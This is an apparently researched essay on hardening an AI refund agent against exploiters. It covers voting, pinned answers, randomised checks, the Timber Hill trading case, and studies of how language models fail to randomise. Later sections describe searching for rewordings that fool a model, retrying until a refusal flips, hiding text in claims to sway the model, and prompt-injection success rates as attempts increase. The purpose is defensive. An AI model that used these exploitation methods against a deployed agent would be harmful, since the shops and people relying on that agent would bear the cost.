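The average error rate doesn't show whether the refund agent's mistakes are spread evenly across claims or concentrated on a few. The agent might err 1% of the time on every undeserved claim, and then voting would practically eliminate its mistakes. But the same average could come from an error rate of 0.3% on 99 claims out of 100 and 70% on the remaining one. Voting would then reduce the overall rate only from 1% to 0.92%, and nearly all the remaining mistakes would fall on one kind of claim, which an exploiter could learn to file. Before relying on votes, the shop should run the model many times on each of a sample of claims and look for any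 that it usually gets wrong.

A vote has to be pinned like any other answer. If the agent holds a new vote each time somebody asks, an exploiter facing an error rate of 0.3 needs about 13 attempts on average instead of 3. This slows him down but won't stop him if he loses nothing by trying again.

### Drawing the votes in advance

The shop could draw 11 seeds once and use them for every claim. Asking again would then give the same answer, but an exploiter could still look for a wording that produces wrong answers on at least six of the 11 seeds. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about how many seeds are enough to make this search fail for most claims.

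They consider a randomised classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories and uses chance to do it. For the shop, the categories are "pay" and "refuse". The exploiter can replace each input with any of N altered versions, such as N ways of wording a claim. The worst-case error of a claim is the error rate on whichever wording is best for the exploiter. The designer picks a margin η between 0 and 1/2 and a small probability δ, draws

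t = (100/η²) × log(N/δ)

seeds in advance, and always takes the majority over these t seeds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of claims on which any wording beats the vote is then at most δ plus the share of claims whose worst-case error was at least 1/2 − η to begin with.

To see why this works, suppose every wording of a claim has an error rate below 1/2 − η. The majority can be wrong on a particular wording only if the seeds are unusually bad for it, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of seeds. So t needs to grow only with the logarithm of N to keep the sum of these probabilities over all N wordings small.

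Suppose an exploiter has a million wordings to choose from, and the shop sets η to 0.2 and δ to 1%. Under the formula, the shop needs about 46,000 seeds, or about 81,000 for a trillion wordings. The formula's constant is larger than necessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, about 290 seeds give the same guarantee for a million wordings. That is still a lot of computing for one refund, although in tests on images Ahmadi and colleagues got slightly better results from 11 fixed draws than from 30 fresh ones.

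If the worst-case error averages 1% over all claims, at most 3.3% of claims can have a worst-case error of 0.3 or more. The theorem then limits the beatable claims to about 4.3%. The exploiter can't beat the vote on the other claims, even if he knows all the seeds and tries all million wordings.

This is a strong guarantee, but a shop would have trouble meeting its conditions. Nobody can list every way of wording a claim, and the theorem doesn't cover wordings outside the list. The 1% also has to hold for the wordings that suit the exploiter best, and a shop that measures its error rate on ordinary customers doesn't know whether it does. If the agent usually gets a claim wrong under some wording, the theorem offers no protection for that claim, for the same reason that 11 votes made an error rate of 0.7 worse.

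### Written rules

The shop could also use ordinary code instead of the model to make the decision. The code might pay if the carrier's records show the parcel was lost or if an employee has seen the damage on a live call, and refuse otherwise. The same facts then lead to the same decision on any machine, after any update and whatever the wording. Staff can read the rule, and customers can too if the shop publishes it.

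A rule still depends on facts that an exploiter may fake. If a language model judges those facts, for instance by watching a video of the lamp, he will concentrate on fooling the model. The rule also can't cover every case. If a neighbour signs for a parcel and then denies having it, for example, the agent must refuse, hand the claim to staff or make up an answer. Making one up is another random draw, so to avoid granting undeserved refunds it is safer to refuse and let staff reconsider.

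Even so, a written rule with a model supplying the facts seems the best starting point for the refund agent. The model then has to answer only small questions, such as whether a lamp is broken, and the shop can store its answers under the order number.

### How exploiters use a pinned mistake

None of these methods guarantees that the pinned answer is right, so an exploiter will look for a situation where it is wrong. Rewording is the easiest way to search, and models sometimes change their choice just because the options come in a different order. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) argue in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* that predictable refusals help automated searches, because the attacker's software can easily recognise a failed attempt and adjust the next one.

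If an agent's answers are fixed, an exploiter who finds a mistake can use it repeatedly. Suppose the agent always pays when a customer writes that the courier left the parcel in the rain. A thousand people who each falsely claim 100 dollars with this story collect 100,000 dollars. If the agent instead drew a new answer for each claim and wrongly paid 1% of the time, they would collect 1,000 dollars on average with one attempt each. Storing decisions by order number limits the damage to one payment per order, but it doesn't help if the same story works for the next order.

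An exploiter who can run a copy of the agent can search faster and more safely, because he can test a million false claims in private and file only one that he knows will succeed. If the agent made fresh draws instead, he would usually learn only the odds from a copy, so a shop that pins its answers has more reason to keep its model and instructions private. It should still assume that they will leak eventually and ask how many of its answers would be wrong if they did.

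### Finding the mistake first

The shop can search for pinned mistakes too, and repeatability makes them much easier to find. If the agent always pays the rain story, a tester will see the mistake on the first try, but if the agent pays it only 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Pinned answers also let staff check a repair with one test. With fresh draws, they need about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and they can't reliably reproduce a mistake that a customer reports, which makes its cause harder to find.

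Before launching a pinned agent, the shop could run it once on 10,000 old claims that staff know to be false. With a 1% error rate, it would find about 100 wrong answers and could correct them before anybody used them. Correcting a stored answer affects only one situation, but changing the model or its instructions can change answers everywhere, including ones that were right, so the shop should run all the old claims again after each change of that kind.

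This is an advantage over fresh draws, but only if the shop looks for mistakes. It has to find all of them, because an exploiter needs only one. An exploiter who uses the same mistake many times leaves a pattern of similar claims, which helps the shop catch him. If nobody is watching for such patterns, he can continue for months.

### Two day traders and Timber Hill

This happened on the Oslo stock exchange in 2007 and 2008. Timber Hill, a brokerage specialising in automated trading, had a program that offered to buy and sell certain shares throughout the day. Its selling price was slightly higher than its buying price, and the firm earned the difference. Two day traders who didn't know each other each worked out how the program set its prices. The judgment in their case by Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), leaves out their names, but Finextra's *Norwegian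 court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

They noticed that the program moved both its prices after every trade, no matter how many shares changed hands. According to the judgment, they first bought a fairly large block of shares from the program, which then raised its prices. They bought a few more at the higher price, and the program raised its prices again. They kept making small purchases until the program's buying price was well above what they had paid for the large block, and then sold everything back to it.

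In an invented example, the program buys shares at 99 kroner and sells them at 101, handling up to 1,000 at a time. It raises both prices by 1 krone after each sale and lowers them by 1 krone after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 shares each at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106. He has now spent 106,200 kroner, and the program is offering to buy at 105. He sells 1,000 shares at 105 and the last 50 at 104, receiving 110,200 kroner and making a profit of 4,000.

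The method also worked in reverse, by selling first and pushing the price down. It needed shares that few others were trading, because other orders would have disturbed the pattern. The traders usually finished within minutes. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper about the program, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

Prosecutors charged one of the men with 42 episodes between November 2007 and March 2008 and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Before brokerage fees, the first made 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442, an overall average of about 5,500 kroner per episode, though they sometimes lost money.

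The pattern was easy to see. The exchange's monitoring system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange suspended trading in one of the shares. Kjøde (2010) writes in *Robotsaken*, a set of seminar slides on the case, that the exchange examined well over 100 incidents. The same three member firms took part in all of them and usually accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading. One Supreme Court judge observed that a human trader would soon have noticed such steady losses and stopped. The program kept making the same mistake because the people responsible for it hadn't noticed.

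In October 2010, the Oslo district court gave the two traders suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted both in October 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two on 2 May 2012. All five judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of market manipulation, according to the prosecutor's slides (Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*). The majority applied an unwritten exception for conduct that the law isn't meant to punish, because the traders had acted openly and on a small scale, had done the market little harm, and had led Timber Hill to correct its program. The two dissenting judges objected that the traders had used the flaw for months when they could have reported it.

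The leading judge for the majority, who wrote that she had reached her conclusion with some doubt, added that a firm may sensibly leave a flaw in its program if fixing it would cost more than the flaw does. The ruling would do little to help someone who files false refund claims, because the court stressed that the traders had given no false information. But a shop can't count on the law to protect it from customers who merely learn its rules and use them.

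Randomising the price changes wouldn't have protected Timber Hill. Suppose the program in the invented example tossed a coin after each trade and moved its prices by 0 or 2 kroner. The average move would still be 1 krone, so a trader who followed the same plan would still make 4,000 kroner on average, and he could make more by selling early whenever the prices rose quickly. The flaw was that the program ignored the size of the trade. If a purchase of 10 shares had moved the prices by only a hundredth as much as a purchase of 1,000, the same plan would have lost him about 1,100 kroner, even though he could predict every price.

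## Randomising answers, and why language models do it badly

Randomising wouldn't have saved Timber Hill, but it helps the shop decide which claims to check, because that decision has no safe fixed answer. To randomise well, the shop has to work out the right odds and then keep to them. Language models often get the odds wrong, and even when given the right odds, they tend to pick the more likely answer every time.

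### Working out the odds

Suppose a cheat gains 100 dollars from a false claim that nobody checks. If the shop does check it, he loses 400 dollars, perhaps because the shop closes his account and cancels his store credit. (The earlier example, with claims of two sizes, had no such penalty.) If the shop checks each claim with probability q, his average profit is

100 × (1 − q) − 400 × q = 100 − 500q

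which is zero when q = 0.2. The shop can therefore remove his profit by checking one claim in five at random, even though four out of five false claims would get through. In general, if he gains G from an unchecked claim and loses L from a checked one, the break-even odds are G/(G + L).

| He gains if unchecked | He loses if checked | Odds of a check that remove his profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.20 |
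| 100 | 900 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 400 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

The cheat in the last row has nothing to lose by trying, so the shop would have to check every claim. It would also have to do so if a cheat could withdraw a claim once the shop flagged it. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If checks catch only 80% of false claims, the cheat's average profit is 100 − 400q, and the shop needs to check with probability 0.25.

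At exactly the break-even odds, a cheat can expect neither to gain nor to lose from a false claim. The shop also has to guess what he stands to gain and lose, so it should check a little more often than the formula gives. At odds of 0.15, he makes 25 dollars per false claim on average, while at 0.25 he loses 25 and the shop wastes only some staff time.

### Why the cheat's incentives set the odds

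The formula doesn't include what a check costs the shop. That looks like a mistake, since a shop would presumably want to check more often if checks were cheap.

Suppose a check costs the shop 10 dollars and an unchecked false claim costs it 100. If a share f of claims are false, each check saves 100f dollars on average, so checking breaks even when 10% of claims are false. If a check costs 20 dollars, the break-even share is 20%. At equilibrium, more expensive checks therefore lead to more cheating, but the probability of a check stays at 0.2. Checking less often would make cheating profitable, so more people would cheat, while checking more often would stop all cheating and leave the shop paying for checks that found nothing.

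A shop that can announce its probability of checking a claim and keep to it has an easier task, because setting that probability just above 0.2 makes cheaters lose money on average. The shop's own costs then matter only for deciding whether to check at all. On 1,000 claims, 200 checks at 10 dollars each cost as much as 20 false claims.

Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models follow this principle. He used a version of matching pennies in which one prize can grow. The Row player wants to match the Column player, who wants to mismatch. With a base prize of 100 dollars and the growing prize at eight times that, the payoffs are these, with Row's first:

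| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

Row should still play Top half the time as the 800-dollar prize grows, because Row's odds have to make Column indifferent and Column's prizes haven't changed. Column has to adjust instead. If Column plays Left with probability 1/8, Row averages 187.50 dollars from either action. When the growing prize is k times the base, the equilibrium probability of Left is 1/k.

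Foster gave this game to three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three that anyone can download and run (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each model played both roles with k at 2, 4 and 8, and made each decision in a new conversation. The 12 versions of the prompt used different letters for the actions and listed them in different orders. The prizes were hypothetical, and the prompt didn't mention randomising.

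With k at 8 and step-by-step reasoning on, every model playing Row chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In the 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt from which Foster took the game, 96% of the human subjects also chose Top. An opponent who knows this can play Right and collect 200 dollars a round instead of the 150 he would average at equilibrium.

The models' reasoning was often better than their choices. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku and classified 45 as containing the correct equilibrium odds, but all 48 argued for a single action. Some of the Column replies chose Right because it had the larger share of the equilibrium mix, though odds of 87.5% are not a reason to play it every time. One Gemma reply noted that it would flip a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

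This is defensible in a game played only once, because at equilibrium every action in the mix has the same expected payoff. That reasoning fails when an opponent can learn from the model's other replies, as a refund agent's customer can by filing claims.

### The likelier answer every time

A model could fail at this game because it picks the wrong odds or because it can't carry out the right ones. To separate the two, Foster also set a task with no opponent and no prizes. The model had to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

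Whenever the two probabilities differed, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter in every reply (3,840 replies each for Gemma and Qwen). Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Averaged over the nine probabilities, the models' actual frequencies differed from the stated ones by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A program that always chose the more likely letter, and split its answers evenly at 50%, would be off by 15.4 points, so asking these models to randomise worked no better than using that program.

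If the shop told its agent to check 20% of claims, the agent would therefore probably check almost none. Foster didn't test 20%, but at 25% none of the six models chose the less likely letter more than 2% of the time. A cheat who was meant to break even would then make nearly 100 dollars from each false claim.

Yang and Zhang (*Failure to Mix*, 2025) had found the same behaviour in eight earlier models. They asked each model to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and sent the request 100 times for each value of p. With p at 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 calls out of 100. All eight models switched abruptly from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1" as p passed 50%.

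Changing the stated odds by one percentage point was enough to override even strong biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon" at even odds, but never answered "sun" when the prompt asked for it 49% of the time.

The models also failed when they had to work out the odds for themselves. Yang and Zhang described a fragment of genetic material that matched genes A and B equally well, in a sample where 1,000 other fragments had matched only A and 1,500 only B. To keep the totals realistic, the model should assign the fragment to A 40% of the time. All five models that received this problem concluded that they should do this, but they almost always chose B.

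### Why the randomness disappears

Modern chat models randomise badly because the probabilities they give to tokens are far from the ones in the instruction. The software draws each token at random at any temperature above zero, so a model told to check one claim in five would do so if it gave "check" a probability of 0.2.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) looked at these probabilities in GPT-4o. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, 37 became the most common answer, at 52%.

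A language model gives each possible token a score, and the difference between two tokens' scores determines their relative odds. At a temperature of 1, a difference of g makes the higher-scoring token eᵍ times as likely as the other. A 70:30 split therefore needs a difference of about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured differences of 3.75 to more than 16 between the scores of the top two tokens, and a difference of 14 already means odds of about 1.2 million to one.

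Temperature divides the difference, so a designer would need a temperature of about 17 to reduce the difference from 14 to 0.85. GPT-4o's maximum is 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. A higher temperature also pushes a choice between two answers towards 50:50, whatever the right odds are. When Gemma played Foster's game without reasoning, with k at 8, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left answers from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%.

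Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant that follows requests. They measured the gap between the answers and the requested mix on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers publish a version from every stage of training, this gap was 0.24 before instruction tuning and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its first, second and third stages.

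Other kinds of additional training didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training, but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. The untuned models still randomised poorly, and all three that Jang and colleagues compared with their tuned versions failed when there were five options with unequal odds.

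Yang and Zhang suggest, but didn't test, that training discourages variety by rewarding models for giving the correct answer to questions that have only one. A model trained this way would treat "check 20% of claims" as a question about whether to check, and would answer no because that is the best single answer.

GPT-4o was much more accurate when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe a mix instead of drawing from it. Its error was 0.03 when it listed the probabilities or wrote out a set of examples in one reply, but at least 0.43 with every prompt that asked for one draw at a time. A model can therefore help work out the odds, as long as something else makes the draw.

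### Alternating and filling quotas

A model that sees its past choices could notice that it has checked too few claims and correct for it. Foster tested this with sequences of ten decisions. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models chose the letter named in the prompt between 49% and 55% of the time. But they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99% of the time, while a fair coin would switch about half the time.

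The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, but coin tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of 48 sequences. When the stated probability of a letter was one third, Gemma chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. When the odds were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron continued to choose the likelier letter almost every time.

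A cheat can easily exploit an agent that checks a fixed quota of claims. If the agent checks exactly two in every ten, the cheat can wait until it has made both checks and then file false claims until the next ten begin.

Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction when they asked for two answers in one reply. When the target probability of "1" was 49%, the models they tested almost always gave "0" first and then "1". Asking for ten answers brought the average closer to the target, but the number of 1s varied much less than it would in independent draws.

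Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show that an agent can play heads and tails equally often and still lose every round. They had two copies of the same model play 50 rounds of matching pennies with the history visible. At temperature zero, both copies of each of the three larger models alternated between heads and tails in step, so each copy played each side half the time. With two of these models, the copy that scored when the coins matched won all 50 rounds, although the prompt gave both copies the correct payoffs and the 50:50 equilibrium.

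A model at temperature zero can't randomise, so this is an extreme case. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 12 unfamiliar games whose only equilibrium was mixed, and none of the four models they tested came close to it, with or without random sampling.

Another pattern to look for is a reaction to the last result. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium odds are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those that independent choices would produce. In 63 of 126 runs, a model's next move depended on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of people in 36 of 90 cases.

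The models also played against a simple bot that repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People beat this bot by 6.4 wins on average, and the models lost to it by about the same margin. A model that really randomised would have broken even on average.

### Giving the model a random number generator

In another part of his experiment, Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1 and decide whether and how to use it. The table shows the average error in the stated-probability task with and without this tool, how often each model requested a number in the matching-pennies game when k was 4 or 8, and how much an opponent could gain in the game as a whole.

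| Model | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) | Requested a number in the game | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
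| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The tool almost solved the stated-probability task. Foster collected a limited number of replies, so even a perfect randomiser would show an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. When the odds were unequal, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron chose the less likely letter 663, 667 and 667 times in 3,840 decisions each, and perfect draws would have averaged 666.

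The tool helped less in the game, where the models also had to choose the odds. Opponents could still gain about 4 to 14% over their equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster estimated this gain by using half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best response and the other half to measure what that response earned.

These four failed in different ways. Gemma requested a number in nearly every game when k was 2, but in only 7% of games with larger prizes, and kept playing Top almost every time. Nemotron usually requested a number but used it to play with the wrong odds. When k was 8, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

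Foster found no gain that he could distinguish from zero for Haiku and Luna, but this doesn't show that there was none. Luna's estimated gain of 3.7% is almost the same as Qwen's 3.9%, and Foster could be confident only about Qwen's because he had four times as many replies from it. The 95% confidence interval for Luna runs up to 9.3%, and Luna still played Top 58% of the time with k at 4 or 8. Foster's opponents were calculations on stored replies, and he leaves open whether live opponents would learn to exploit the models.

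In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Lingyu Yang (2025) looked only at whether models decide to randomise, using a game in which two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the player with the faster horse wins a point. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. In every round, the software offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore.

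The weaker of the five models mostly ignored the offer, regardless of the prompt. The stronger ones accepted it much more often when they were told that random play was the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. Each pair played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the evidence is thin, but it agrees with Foster's. The models randomised more reliably when given the right odds than when they had to decide for themselves.

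### Making randomness out of text

There is some good evidence that a model can randomise its answers without any outside tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then compute their choice from it. The models usually added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after a division, or did a more elaborate calculation of the same kind.

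To check one claim in five this way, the agent could write a string of characters, add up their codes, and check the claim only if the total is divisible by 5. If it writes "q7Xz", the codes are 113, 55, 88 and 122. They add up to 378, which isn't divisible by 5, so the agent lets the claim through unchecked.

The characters don't have to be very random, because adding them evens out their biases. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for strings of independently chosen characters. If there are M possible remainders, where M is a prime number, and the remainder of character i differs from an even spread by dᵢ, the result differs from an even spread by at most

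(√(M − 1)/2) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × … × 2dₙ

Suppose that for every character, one of the five remainders comes up 45% of the time instead of 20%. Each dᵢ is then 0.25, and with ten characters the bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

The method worked well on five models. Misaki and Akiba asked each model to answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, and scored how far its answers were from that split, with 0 being a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 117 with an ordinary prompt, the score for answering tails every time, and 9.6 with the string. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 70 to 1.5, as good as the 1.9 that an ordinary random number generator scored on samples of the same size.

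They also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots, over 100 games each. Only the bots could see past moves. With the string, the model's average score was close to zero. It did worse when simply told to choose at random, and lost consistently when it could play as it liked.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, who found that walking GPT-4o through a sampling procedure hardly helped. The likely explanation is that their procedure relied on the model to name a random number, so a model that usually names 42 would usually end up with the same answer. With a long string, a small variation in any character can change the result. The models in Foster's experiment could have written such strings too, but his prompt didn't tell them to. By his keyword count, about 65% of Gemma's replies in the stated-probability task described an imaginary draw,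 yet Gemma gave the more likely letter every time the odds were unequal.

Misaki and Akiba point out some limits. Small models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, often get the arithmetic wrong. A model may also use only the first character of its string, which brings back that character's bias. Longer reasoning produced better randomness in their tests, so good draws take more computing. Rock-paper-scissors has well-known equilibrium odds, so the matches against bots tested how well the model carried out a mix and hardly tested whether it could find one. A model that held off those ten bots could still lose to an opponent who has studied it.

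A further problem for a refund agent is that the model writes the string after reading the claim. A cheat might include text in the claim that influences the string or the calculation, and staff would find it hard to notice. The method makes sense where a designer can't add any software around the model, but a shop that can randomise with a line of code has no reason to take the risk.

### A procedure for the shop

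The shop should keep the odds in its own software, in a table that gives the probability of a check for each size of claim. Staff can calculate them with G/(G + L) and revise them when the penalties or the success rate of checks change. A model can help with the calculation, provided staff verify the result. Foster similarly advises prescribing the odds and supplying a randomiser wherever the right odds are known.

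The software should draw its random numbers from the operating system's secure generator, the kind used to make encryption keys. Generators meant for simulations are less suitable, because an outsider can sometimes work out their future output from their past output. Once a claim is final, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and orders a check if the number is below 0.2.

The random number also has to determine the action. In Foster's experiment the models could ignore the number, and even a model that uses it can cheat by choosing the rule after seeing the number. If the number is 0.1, the agent checks the claim under the rule "check if it is below 0.2" but not under the rule "check if it is 0.8 or above", though both rules give the intended 20% chance of a check. In the stated-probability task, Gemma followed the usual rule in 4,088 of 4,320 decisions and the reversed one in the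 other 232. This did not visibly distort its frequencies, but the shop can prevent such switching by having the software send the video request itself. The model can still write the message and judge the video.

Before launch, the shop should test the whole system, because a programming mistake or a staff member trying to help can change the probability of a check. It could write the same claim in a dozen ways and submit each version 500 times. If the probability is set to 0.2, each version should receive about 100 checks, with the count between about 82 and 118 in 95% of cases. With a dozen versions, there is roughly a 46% chance that at least one falls outside this range by luck, so staff should repeat the test for any version that does.

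Pooling results across the prompt versions would hide the most dangerous faults. In Foster's game with k at 2, Gemma, playing Row, chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so its overall share of Top was exactly 50%. Similarly, an agent that checks every claim mentioning a courier and no others might check 20% of claims overall, but a cheat could avoid every check by not mentioning a courier.

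After launch, the shop can test its records for independence. Among 1,000 claims it should find about 200 checks, about 40 of them straight after another check. An agent that checks every fifth claim would also make 200 checks, but none would be consecutive. The shop can use a chi-square test, as Zheng and colleagues did, to see whether the odds of a check change after one that caught somebody. It can also copy Foster's method of playing the opponent, by searching one half of the records for a profitable pattern and trying it on the other half.

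None of these tests can prove that the draws are unpredictable, because a sequence can have the right frequencies and still follow a known rule. The shop has to rely instead on the quality of its random source and on keeping each result hidden until the customer can no longer change his claim.

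## What happens to a randomised agent that can be asked again

Good odds and a secure random number generator protect the shop only while a customer has to accept the first answer he gets. If he can ask again, he can keep asking until he gets an answer that the agent gives only once in a hundred times. How well the agent is protected then depends on how many times he can ask.

### The chance of succeeding at least once

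Say that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Let N be the average number of attempts the exploiter needs, and p the probability that any one attempt succeeds. He always makes the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it leaves him where he started, needing N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

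| Attempts | Chance of success at p = 1% | Chance of success at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

Making the agent ten times more accurate may take the designer months, while the exploiter only has to run his script ten times as long. Limiting attempts is more effective. If the shop allows three attempts per order, a 1% error rate gives the exploiter about a 3% chance on each order, however patient he is.

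A failed attempt also gives him no reason to stop. His chances are the same as before, so if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too. This changes if the attempts aren't independent, for instance because the agent can see earlier refusals in the customer's file and becomes less likely to pay.

### Why an average error rate misleads

The formula uses the p of a single claim, but a shop usually knows only an average over many claims. The uneven agent from the discussion of majority votes errs 0.3% of the time on 99 claims out of 100 and 70% of the time on the remaining one. Its average error rate is 1%, the same as that of an agent that errs 1% of the time on every claim. The table shows the chance that an exploiter gets a randomly chosen false claim through.

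| Attempts | 1% on every claim | 0.3% on most claims, 70% on a few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 95% |

An exploiter with only one claim to make usually does worse against the uneven agent than against the even one, because most kinds of claim succeed less often than the average. But many exploiters can choose what to claim, and the average understates the danger from them. One who tries each of the 100 kinds of claim once has a 78% chance of at least one payment from the uneven agent, compared with 63% from the even one. Once he knows which kind is weak, he needs 1.4 attempts per refund instead of 100.

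### Refusals that change from run to run

Tests show that language models change their answers to some repeated requests but not others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests drew replies with different labels.

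Some of these changes were small. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. At temperature zero, 81 requests to one model, Qwen 2.5, received mixed labels across the five seeds, and in at least nine of those cases all five replies were identical.

When only the seed varied, the average share of requests with mixed labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, so a designer who looked only at average compliance might choose the setting at which the answers varied most. Larsen suspects that some of the replies at that temperature were too incoherent to help anybody.

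The subject of the request mattered even more. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm.

Of 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For each of these, Larsen estimated the average number of attempts an exploiter would need, and the median was two. The other 3,050 are not necessarily safe, because a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would still fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time. The models are small by 2026 standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are more consistent.

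### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish how often attacks on their larger models succeed as the number of attempts grows. Most of the figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from a benchmark the company built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface come from that model's system card. The last column below shows what the formula gives if every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

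| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Success rose with the number of attempts in every case, but more slowly than the formula predicts. This pattern would appear if some targets were weaker than others, since an attacker would quickly get past the weak ones and then keep failing against the rest. About a third of the attacks on Opus 4.5 still hadn't succeeded after 100 attempts, whereas only 1% would have remained if all the targets had been equally weak.

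These figures don't isolate the effect of randomness. The newer benchmark contains 1,130 different attacks, and an attacker who varies his approach could eventually succeed even against an agent that always gives the same response to the same input. The figures also may not be comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some.

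The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. With the graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would do little to protect a shop whose exploiters use scripts.

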